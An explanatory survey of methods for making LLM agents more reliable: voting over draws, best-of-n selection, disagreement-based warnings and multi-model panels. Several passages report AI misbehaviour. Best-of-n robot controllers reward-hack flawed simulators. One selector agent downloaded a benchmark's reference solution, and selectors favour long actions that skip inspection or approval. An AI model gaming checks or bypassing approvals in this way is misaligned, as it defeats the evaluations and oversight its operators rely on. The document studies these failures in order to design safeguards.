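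With more than two possible answers, the winner doesn't need a majority. A right answer with a probability of 40% will usually beat six wrong ones with 10% each. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a guarantee for this case. If there are A possible answers and the likeliest leads the runner-up by a margin γ, a vote over K draws returns the likeliest with probability at least

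1 − (A − 1) e^(−Kγ²/2).

If there are five possible answers and the most likely one leads the runner-up by 50 percentage points, 36 draws are enough for 95% certainty that the vote will select it. With a lead of 5 points, the formula gives about 3,500 draws. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer will often be enough, but close races still take many draws to settle. The guarantee is only that the vote will select the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the vote is right approaches zero as the number of draws grows.

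### What votes miss

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open reasoning models answer 150 competition maths questions, with 16 draws per vote. The votes were right 78.4% of the time. When a vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 draws in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect judge choosing among them could not have corrected the other 57%.

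They then drew eight more answers from the same model and changed the vote only if enough of these agreed on a different answer. Votes seldom changed when the threshold was five or six out of eight, and never changed when it was seven or eight. When the original vote was wrong, the new answers usually disagreed with each other, so an operator can treat disagreement as a warning.

Asking the model to write programs and running them worked better. When at least six of eight programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 and changed no right ones. This may have helped because a program's output depends partly on something other than the model's reasoning, but the study didn't isolate the cause.

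Voting also does little for a model that gives nearly the same answer every time. *SafeLawBench* (2025), a test of models on legal questions about safety, found that voting improved the average score of 18 of 20 models, but the changes were tiny for models whose answers varied little, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone stopped solving the puzzle beyond five or six disks.

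The system, called MAKER, gives every move to a separate agent:

1. Software shows a fresh agent the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The agent writes the next move and the position that results.
3. If the answer is malformed or exceeds 750 tokens, the software discards it and draws another.
4. The software counts identical answers and keeps drawing until one of them leads every other by k votes.
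5. The winning position goes to the next agent.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, with k = 3. They drew the first vote at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The rule in step 4 is efficient because it spends extra votes only where the race is close. To see how often it fails, suppose that each vote is right with probability r and that all wrong votes go to one rival answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains m wrong votes, it contains m + k right ones, so its probability is r^(m+k) (1 − r)^m. Now swap every vote, right for wrong. The rival wins, and the probability becomes (1 − r)^(m+k) r^m. The second probability is the first multiplied by

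((1 − r) / r)^k,

whatever m is. These are therefore the odds of the wrong answer winning, and when they are small they are nearly equal to its probability. At r = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes an error 99 times rarer:

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong move per step | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
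| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.08 |

The actual model's error rate was lower than this, on the order of 1 in 1,000 for answers of ordinary length. At that rate, k = 3 would produce an expected 0.001 errors or so over the whole puzzle.

Small steps are essential to the method. If an agent made 1,000 moves in each draw, and each move were 99% reliable, only about one draw in 23,000 would be entirely right, and getting matching answers would take a very long time.

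### Why the puzzle suits voting

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, which was only roughly true. If all steps had been equally hard, at most one or two should have had errors in both of their first two votes. Far more steps had such errors when the researchers accepted answers of up to 2,048 tokens and repaired faulty formatting. Discarding the malformed and overlong answers removed many of these shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had misread the position and then repeatedly contradicted itself.

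Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, more than any other. In several draws, the model read one peg upside down, mistook its bottom disk for the top one and proposed the same illegal move. But it wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the software counted these as different answers, which split the wrong votes, and the right answer eventually won.

A step where the model's most likely answer was wrong would have ruined the solution. At a step with r = 0.4, the rule would choose the wrong answer 77% of the time with k = 3 and 98% of the time with k = 10. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between draws so that one bad phrasing does not affect every vote.

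The puzzle also has advantages that most agent work lacks. Each step has one right move, software can compare answers character by character, and a few lines of text describe everything the agent needs to know. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. A support agent answering an angry customer has many acceptable replies, may lack an important fact, and has no ready-made list of small steps to follow.

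In an early attempt to relax these limits, the researchers had agents vote on how to break up a multiplication problem as well as on the answers. The system solved all its five-digit multiplications and about 95% of its six-digit ones. This goes beyond following a fixed strategy, but multiplication still has a single right answer that anyone can check.

### Letting a scorer choose

When outputs are too varied to count, an operator can let a scorer pick the best of n draws. The scorer might be another model, a set of software tests or a simulator. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each choice. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a given output, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, then

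chance that the scorer chooses the output = F^n − G^n.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above the output, and the second removes the cases in which the output was never drawn.

Suppose each draw produces a particular harmful action with probability p. If the scorer ranks that action above every other output, F is 1 and G is 1 − p, so the chance of selecting it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. If the scorer ranks it below every other output, F is p and G is 0, so the chance is p^n. The table uses p = 0.001 and n = 16.

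| Where the scorer ranks the harmful action | Chance of choosing it | Harmful choices in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Above all other draws | 1.59% | 15,900 |
| Above 90% of other draws | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| No ranking, random choice | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Above half of other draws | 0.00005% | 0.5 |
| Below all other draws | 10^−48 | None |

With 16 draws, selecting the highest-scoring one makes a harmful action more frequent only if that action outscores more than about 83% of the alternatives. Selection therefore protects quite well when harmful actions get average scores. The danger comes from harmful actions that score very well, such as a quick fix that skips an approval.

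A safety check that blocks most harmful actions is not enough if the scorer ranks the ones the check misses highest. Suppose 0.1% of draws are harmful and the check blocks 90% of those. With a single draw, 0.01% of decisions end in harm. With 16 draws and such a scorer, 0.16% do, which is more than the 0.1% from a single draw with no check.

Even a perfect scorer must be able to reject every draw. If the agent proposes a harmful action 99% of the time, all 16 draws are harmful in 85% of cases, and a scorer that has to pick one will then pick a harmful action.

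### Scorers that reward flawed outputs

The more draws there are, the more the result depends on the outputs the scorer rates highest. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that with 64 draws, about half of the choices come from the 1% of the model's outputs with the highest scores. A scorer can therefore do well on average and still fail in use because the outputs it rates highest are bad. In one of the paper's experiments, a scorer that saw the answers to maths problems but not the questions did best with four draws. With 256, the share of correct choices was 6 percentage points lower.

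However, when Gui and colleagues tested scorers on public collections of answers in several subjects, more draws rarely made the results worse, and did so only in code generation.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) also studied code, but with a simpler form of selection in which an operator redraws a program until one passes a set of tests. Suppose 20% of draws are right and pass, while 5% are wrong but pass. After one try, the operator has accepted a wrong program in 5% of cases. With unlimited tries, some program always passes, and it is wrong in 5/(20 + 5), or 20%, of cases. Redrawing cannot reduce the share of accepted programs that are wrong, because the tests cannot distinguish the wrong programs that pass from the right ones.

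One study drew at least 200 programs per task from models such as Llama 3.1 and assigned a penalty to false passes, which are faulty programs that pass the check. The best number of tries was often below ten, even when computation was treated as free. For weak models it could be zero if the penalty for a hidden bug exceeded the benefit of a working program. Weaker models also produced more false passes, and false passes tended to be common on the tasks that needed many tries.

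The most direct evidence on safety comes from simulated robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 short sequences of arm movements at a time. A simulator predicted each sequence's effect and scored it for progress and safety, such as keeping clear of a person's hand. They then deliberately introduced errors into the simulator, for example by making the predicted arm respond too strongly.

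| Across 60 tasks | Runs with a safety violation | Runs completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 10.3% | 43.8% |
| 75 draws, flawed simulators | 9.1% | 47.0% |
| 75 draws, accurate simulator | 4.5% | 49.8% |

Selection with flawed simulators was still slightly better on average than no selection. On some tasks it was much worse. When the robot had to place a banana and the simulator underestimated its movements, violations rose from 40% of runs with 5 draws to 80% with 50. (Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it shows the effect clearly, and each figure comes from only ten runs.)

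Another rule chose only among movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of decisions in which it chose an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 draws to 161 with 75 draws. The simulator had predicted that all of those movements were safe, so applying its predictions more strictly could not have excluded them.

Choosing at random among the high-scoring draws, with better scores more likely to be chosen, reduced the problem in some settings. For a simulated arm that responded too weakly, violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%. No single amount of randomness worked best for every kind of error.

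### Choosing an agent's next action

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies selection to agents that work by typing commands into a computer. At every turn, one model proposes N actions. A second model, the selector, reads the task, the history and the proposed actions, but not the reasoning behind those proposals, and picks the one action to run.

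One study tested two open models four times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the selector.

| Proposing model | Proposals per turn | Tasks solved | Average turns | Tokens written, relative to one proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1 |
| | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6 to 3.9 times |
| | 8 | 76.7% | 34 to 37 | 5.6 to 6.3 times |
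| Qwen3.6 35B | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1 |
| | 4 | 52.8% | 40 | 5.2 to 5.7 times |
| | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2 to 8.7 times |

The agents also became more consistent, solving more tasks in all four attempts. But both selectors solve over 80% of these tasks when working alone, according to public evaluations that used somewhat different software. An operator with access to one of these selectors might get better results by having it do the whole task.

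The selectors picked actions that edit files, run tests or install software more often than a random choice from the same proposals would, and they less often picked actions that only read or inspect. They also favoured long commands that do several things at once, and avoided malformed commands and pointless repetition.

This explains why the runs became shorter, and it might make agents either safer or less safe. Agents that test their work more often should make fewer mistakes. But inspection is how an agent finds out that a folder holds the only copy of a customer's files or that a change needs approval, and a long chain of commands leaves fewer chances to stop halfway. The selector was told to look for "genuine progress toward completing the task", and its instructions did not mention permission or whether an action could be undone.

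An example based on the np bound shows how much the selector can affect risk. Suppose each proposal independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. An agent that makes one proposal per turn for 65 turns has a 6.3% chance of taking at least one harmful action. With eight proposals per turn and only 34 turns, the chance is 3.3% if the selector chooses without regard to harm, nearly zero if it reliably rejects harmful proposals, and 24% if it always picks a harmful proposal when there is one.

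In a side analysis of 36 hard tasks, Bhandari and colleagues used an AI judge to look for risky actions taken without approval. Their share fell by 7 percentage points for Qwen and rose by 1 point for K2-Horizon, but neither change was statistically significant.

They also checked whether selection encouraged cheating, such as copying a published solution. The judge found cheating in 0.7% of successful runs with selection and 0.9% without. In one run, though, the selector itself picked a proposal to visit the benchmark's online repository, then further proposals that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution.

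In another failure, selection did worse than a vote would have. An agent had to merge three files and label the results `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`. Six of the eight proposals used those labels, so a count would have favoured them. Kimi K3, the selector, instead chose a proposal that used `a`, `b` and `c`, because that proposal ran its script immediately while most of the others only wrote theirs. The run failed, although the agent had solved the task in all four attempts without a selector.

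### Comparing actions before they run

An operator could instead let an agent complete n runs and keep the best. This is reasonable for writing code in isolated copies of a project, but it offers no protection where actions have real effects. If a run emails a patient's records to the wrong person, discarding that run doesn't undo the email, even if the scoring is perfect. Bhandari and colleagues also object that an agent working on someone's own computer has no spare copies of that computer for parallel runs.

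For actions with real effects, the software therefore has to compare proposals before executing any of them. Voting then requires a way to decide when two proposals are the same. Exact matching worked for disks on pegs, but there are many ways to write a command that deletes a file. Suppose that seven out of ten draws ask a customer for a photo of the broken goods, each in different words, and three issue an identical $500 refund. Exact matching gives the refund three votes and every other proposal one, so the refund wins. If the software groups proposals by what they would do, the request for a photo wins seven to three.

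Software can group actions by effect in several ways. It can compare only the fields that matter, such as the payee and amount of a payment. It can run each proposal on a copy of the database or in a simulator and compare the results, much as Khurdi's software compared databases to detect damage. Or it can use a model to check whether two proposals are equivalent, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest for steps without a single correct wording.

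All of these methods can fail. A simulator may mispredict the effect, as in the robot experiments, and a model that judges equivalence may make the same mistake as the agent. The grouping can also be too coarse. If the software records only that a proposal "deletes a folder", five draws that delete a temporary folder and four that delete a customer's folder count as nine votes for the same action, and the software may run either deletion.

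## Disagreement between draws as a warning sign

A vote among several draws from the same point keeps the most common output but discards information about how much the draws differed. Software can use that information as a warning and stop the agent before it acts if the draws disagree.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known version of this check comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed may give a different answer. When asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar but wrong one. The simpler form of their method has three steps:

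1. Draw several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, where p_c is the share of answers in group c.

Suppose a support agent answers the same question about the returns period ten times. If all ten answers mean "30 days", H is 0, even if the wording differs. If six mean 30 days, three mean 14 days and one means 60 days, H is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33, or about 1.3. Ten different periods would give the maximum, 3.3. The operator picks a threshold, say 1, above which the agent does not answer.

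Researchers usually score such checks by AUROC, the chance that a check rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

Grouping can still go wrong. One model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some draws and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method split these answers into two groups and flagged a correct answer.

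### What five fresh draws would catch

A simpler rule for an agent's actions is to draw five fresh proposals and flag the original if none matches it. If each fresh draw matches with probability q, the chance of a flag is (1 − q)^5. The table applies this formula to a harmful action with no equivalents, so q is the probability of drawing that action.

| Probability of the harmful action | Chance of a flag when the agent proposes it | Harmful actions per 10,000 decisions, unchecked | Harmful actions that pass the check |
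|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 10 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 90% | 200 | 19 |
| 20% | 33% | 2,000 | 1,345 |
| 80% | 0.03% | 8,000 | 7,997 |

The check is therefore good at catching rare draws but rarely catches an action that the agent usually takes in that situation. If single proposals carried the same risk as full runs in Khurdi's review-board task, the rule would flag the forbidden change 43% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B.

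The formula contains only the probability of a match, so it applies equally to harmless actions. Say an agent can look up an order with any of ten equally likely commands. If the software compares the text of the commands, it flags a harmless lookup 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. It never flags one if it compares what the commands do, because they all do the same thing.

Matching text can also hide a real difference. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that two identical calls may return different results if the environment has changed between them.

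Changing the rule trades one kind of error for another. With ten fresh draws instead of five, the false alarm rate for the order lookup falls from 59% to 35%, but the chance of catching the 2% action falls from 90% to 82%. If the operator requires at least three matches out of five, the check catches the 2% action almost every time, but it also flags 6% of actions with a probability of 80%, whether harmful or not.

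### Errors that every draw repeats

In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic". In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude more generally that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

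Mistakes that repeat across every draw are common enough to matter. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) drew ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B, and all ten were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. The share of hallucinations that go undetected must be at least that high, because answers that differ only in wording also have an entropy of zero. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of hallucinations on questions where the model had the relevant knowledge, depending on the model and the measure.

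Li and colleagues tried to make such errors easier to detect by training models to word the same answer in many ways. After training, the models' answers became less consistent in meaning, mainly where they were wrong. For Llama on the same questions, the best version raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.759, a modest gain that requires access to the model's weights.

### Tool calls

Semantic entropy loses its advantage when the output is a tool call. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters. On all solvable tasks combined, semantic entropy from ten draws had an AUROC of 0.72, or 0.74 when the software ignored trivial differences such as argument order. A score from a single greedy draw reached 0.76. That score is the probability the model assigns to the whole call, calculated by multiplying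 the probabilities of its tokens.

This is because tool calls leave the model little freedom. The average token in a call had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions. If one token in a call has a probability of 90% and all the others are nearly certain, ten draws will be identical about 35% of the time. The entropy will then be zero, wrongly suggesting that every token was certain. The single-draw score reflects the 90% probability directly.

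In one example, Qwen2.5-7B had to look up the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* and added a year that the function does not accept. The sampled calls all contained this mistake and differed only in details such as quotation mark style.

The single-draw score needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It may also work less well for models that reason before they act. Once the reasoning has led to a mistake, the call that follows may have a probability close to 1, even though a fresh draw with new reasoning might avoid the mistake. Ye and colleagues did not test this.

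In *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to decide whether an agent should abstain, based on two to five repeated calls. They scored each right call 1, each wrong call −1 and each abstention 0, then averaged the scores. On their largest test set, the classifier raised the score of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.34 to 0.45 using only the text of the calls, and to 0.54 using token probabilities and the model's internal activations as well. On simple Python calls, the text-only version lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.69 because it blocked more right calls than wrong ones.

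### Whole runs

An operator can also repeat the whole run and compare the results. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 questions with search tools, ten times each. For each model, Mehta chose whichever measure of disagreement best predicted that the most common answer was wrong. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Questions flagged | Flagged, answer wrong | Flagged, answer right | Wrong but not flagged |
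|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88 | 21 | 67 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 22 | 40 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49 | 22 | 27 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 31 | 12 | 26 |

Every model had many false alarms or many misses, and most had both. Even so, answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy for three of the models from 74–82% to 87–88%, though they then answered 54–62% of the questions. For Gemini, the same rule raised accuracy only from 72% to 73%. Voting among three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points for any model.

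Disagreement is a weaker signal for more consistent models. In 61% of the cases where Claude's most common answer was wrong, its ten runs had taken at most two different routes, compared with 25% for Llama. (Some of these "errors" were correct answers in a form the grader did not recognise.) This fits what Kelly and colleagues found for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which, when it failed a question, almost always failed it on every try.

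In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models on multi-step tasks such as airline customer service. They compared one run with three others and had a separate model judge whether the outcomes were equivalent. Agreement between runs predicted success well for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, with an AUROC of 0.87. For GPT-4o mini on telecom tasks, the AUROC was 0.34, which is worse than guessing. That agent succeeded only 11% of the time, so when two of its runs agreed, both had usually failed.

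Neither study shows that the check would prevent harm, because both studies analysed completed runs. As with voting, an operator would need to compare proposals before the agent acts on one. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried redrawing only the next action, with one model on 50 tasks, and used disagreement between the draws to predict whether the whole run would succeed. The AUROC was at most 0.59, but a single action often doesn't determine whether a run succeeds. A test of whether redrawing catches individual harmful actions would be more informative.

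The check also fails silently if the draws are not random. Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same actions in more than 99% of Mehta's runs, despite a temperature of 0.7, until Mehta set top-p to 0.95. An operator who took that agreement as confidence would have approved nearly everything. Using the same seed for every draw would cause the same problem.

### Costs and false alarms

Taking five extra draws at every step makes an agent generate about six times as much text. Running the draws in parallel limits the delay, but the agent still has to wait for the slowest one. Checking only actions that are hard to undo requires far fewer draws. In a 65-step run with three such actions, it takes 15 extra draws instead of 325.

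Asking the model to assess its own run takes only one extra call. Bouchard and Chauhan found this almost as good as comparing runs, with the best self-assessment method averaging 0.69 across their tests and the best comparison method averaging 0.71. In Mehta's tests, however, the models' own confidence ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for disagreement between runs. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so an operator has to test both methods on their own agent. Bouchard and Chauhan warn against using any of these scores as a safety gate without such a test.

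When failures are rare, most flags are false alarms even if the check is accurate. Support agent A wrongly denies 100 of every 100,000 refund requests. If the check flags all of those denials and 2% of the agent's correct decisions, it raises about 2,100 flags, and only one in 21 is a real error. A person who reviews them may soon start approving everything.

Whether to block flagged actions depends on the stakes. If a right action is worth B, a wrong one costs L and a blocked one is worth nothing, blocking pays when

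chance that a flagged action is wrong > B / (B + L).

For Claude in Mehta's tests, that chance was 21 out of 88, so blocking is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 3.2 times as much harm as a right one does good. Wrongly deleting a customer's files would do that much harm, but a wrong answer to a trivia question might not.

### After a flag

Instead of blocking an action, software can pass the decision to a stronger model. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action, and a larger one takes over when the small one is too uncertain. *ReDAct* measures uncertainty with scores that require less computation and no repeated draws. Passing on the decision helps only if the larger model does not make the same mistake.

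The agent can also ask the user. Lin and colleagues distinguish draws that differ because the request is ambiguous from draws that differ because the model lacks a fact. If a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order", only the customer can say which one they mean. If the agent doesn't know the returns policy, it should look the policy up, since the customer may not know it either.

Researchers have also tested resampling-based monitoring protocols for models they assume to be untrustworthy. In simulated settings, these protocols reduced harm but had some drawbacks.

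Lin and colleagues argue that a risk score alone cannot determine the right response, because equally uncertain actions may differ greatly in how easy they are to undo. Opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, but sending an email to the wrong person is not. They therefore compare the expected results of stepping in and of letting the agent continue. Stepping in usually helps most before the agent commits itself, so even a correct warning may be useless if it comes late.

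A reversible step is often the best response to a flag. The agent can save the email as a draft, or move the folder to an archive instead of deleting it, so a false alarm does little harm. An operator can also require such steps for every irreversible action, whether or not the draws disagree. This gives some protection when every draw makes the same mistake.

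## Combining different models

Redrawing does not fix the errors of support agent B, because nearly all its wrongful denials come from one odd wording. An operator could also send each request to a second company's model and deny the refund only if both models deny it. If the second model handles the odd wording correctly, almost all of agent B's wrongful denials disappear. If it gets the wording wrong too, the customer still gets no refund. The value of a second model therefore depends on how often the two fail in the same situations, and different models often do.

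### The effective number of votes

To measure how alike two models are, researchers mark each question 1 if a model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, then compute the correlation r between the two models' lists. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same questions. Suppose that n models have the same error rate and that every pair has the same r. By the variance formula for copies that fail together, the share of models that are wrong then varies from question to question as much as it would for a smaller number of independent models:

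effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) r).

Nine judges with r = 0.4 count as 9/4.2, or about two.

| Correlation r | 3 models | 9 models | 100 models | Limit, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove a similar limit for accuracy. In their theory, a model's chance of error on a question depends partly on a difficulty that all models share and partly on luck of its own. If each model is right with probability α, and ρ is the weight of the shared part, then even the best way of combining infinitely many models is wrong with probability

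Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, with ρ = 0.4, this comes to about 9%. (Here ρ describes the hidden difficulty, so it is not the same number as r.)

### How panels perform

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation of equally accurate but independent judges.

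Unanimous verdicts were also much less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such pairs.

Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with the human majority isn't always wrong, but ambiguity does not explain the correlation between the judges' errors. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 independent votes, and on a different test with definite right answers they counted as 1.99. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

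Other tasks give similar numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, which makes 30 draws equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures and found that, by a related measure, they were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent votes. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

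*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions at temperature zero. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Majority voting can help, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not. The average model was right only 75% of the time, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. An operator who doesn't know which model is best would gain from voting, but would gain more by using a modest set of test questions to identify that model.

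They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answers but voting fails to extract them. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence of what the models know.

### When every model is wrong

A vote, or any other rule that picks one of the models' answers, fails when all the models are wrong. If this happens on a share β of questions, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%, with a margin of error from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best single model scored 83.6%, and choosing among all 67 models' answers could have raised the score to at most 94.8%.

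Some of these joint failures may be grading errors. The grader was a program that matched final answers, and 83.6% is a low score for the best current models on problems of this kind.

The format of the questions had a large effect on how often all the models failed together. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. There were no questions that every model got wrong with the options, but there were 10 without them, probably because weak models could no longer guess the right option. An agent usually has to write its own action instead of choosing from a short list, so multiple-choice tests probably make groups of models look safer than they are.

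The correlation r cannot reveal β. Take three models that are each wrong half the time, and four equally common kinds of question:

- In the first group, all three models are wrong on one kind of question, and a different single model is wrong on each of the other three kinds.
- In the second group, no model is wrong on one kind of question, and a different pair is wrong on each of the other three kinds.

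In both groups, any two models are wrong together on 25% of questions, so r is 0 and the formula gives three full votes. But all three models are wrong together on 25% of questions in the first group and on none in the second.

This matters most for rare situations. Chen uses a simple model in which a share π of questions defeats every model, while on the rest each model errs independently with probability a. All m models are then wrong with probability

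β = π + (1 − π) a^m.

With π = 1% and a = 10%, any one model is wrong 10.9% of the time and r is only 0.08, so ten models are worth nearly six independent votes. Requiring three models to agree cuts the chance of a joint error to 1.1%, and requiring ten cuts it to 1.0%. Adding models removes chance errors but not errors on the 1% of questions that every model gets wrong. Measuring β directly requires questions with known answers, and many of them if β is small, as with any other rare failure.

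### Choosing models that differ

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite their different makers. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel to 1.93 votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard pairs.

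Families mattered more in Bugaud's tests, where the correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Five of the 17 models were variants of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, and could outvote better ones. Giving each family a single vote recovered about a quarter of the questions on which the majority had outvoted the best model. But on the main benchmark it lost 1.5 percentage points on a much larger group of easy questions, because weak families now counted as much as strong ones, and the overall score hardly changed. A version that gave stronger families more weight gained 0.5 points on that benchmark and lost 0.6 on another.

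For a check in which a second model has to approve the first one's output, the useful quantity is the chance that both accept the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this chance as

p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second comes from correlation. When errors are rare, the second term is nearly all of it. If two models each propose a harmful action in 0.1% of situations, independent errors would coincide once in a million situations. With r = 0.4, they coincide once in 2,500.

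The formula also shows that a more accurate checker can help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's. Suppose that two models each accept 10% of false claims and r is 0.36, so 4.2% of false claims get past both. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%. Halving one model's error rate while keeping r at 0.36 lowers it to 2.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

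They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An operator asks both models, in separate queries, to judge a claim and its opposite, such as "this payment is above the limit" and "this payment is not above the limit". One of these must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on their shared error rate, because the check misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

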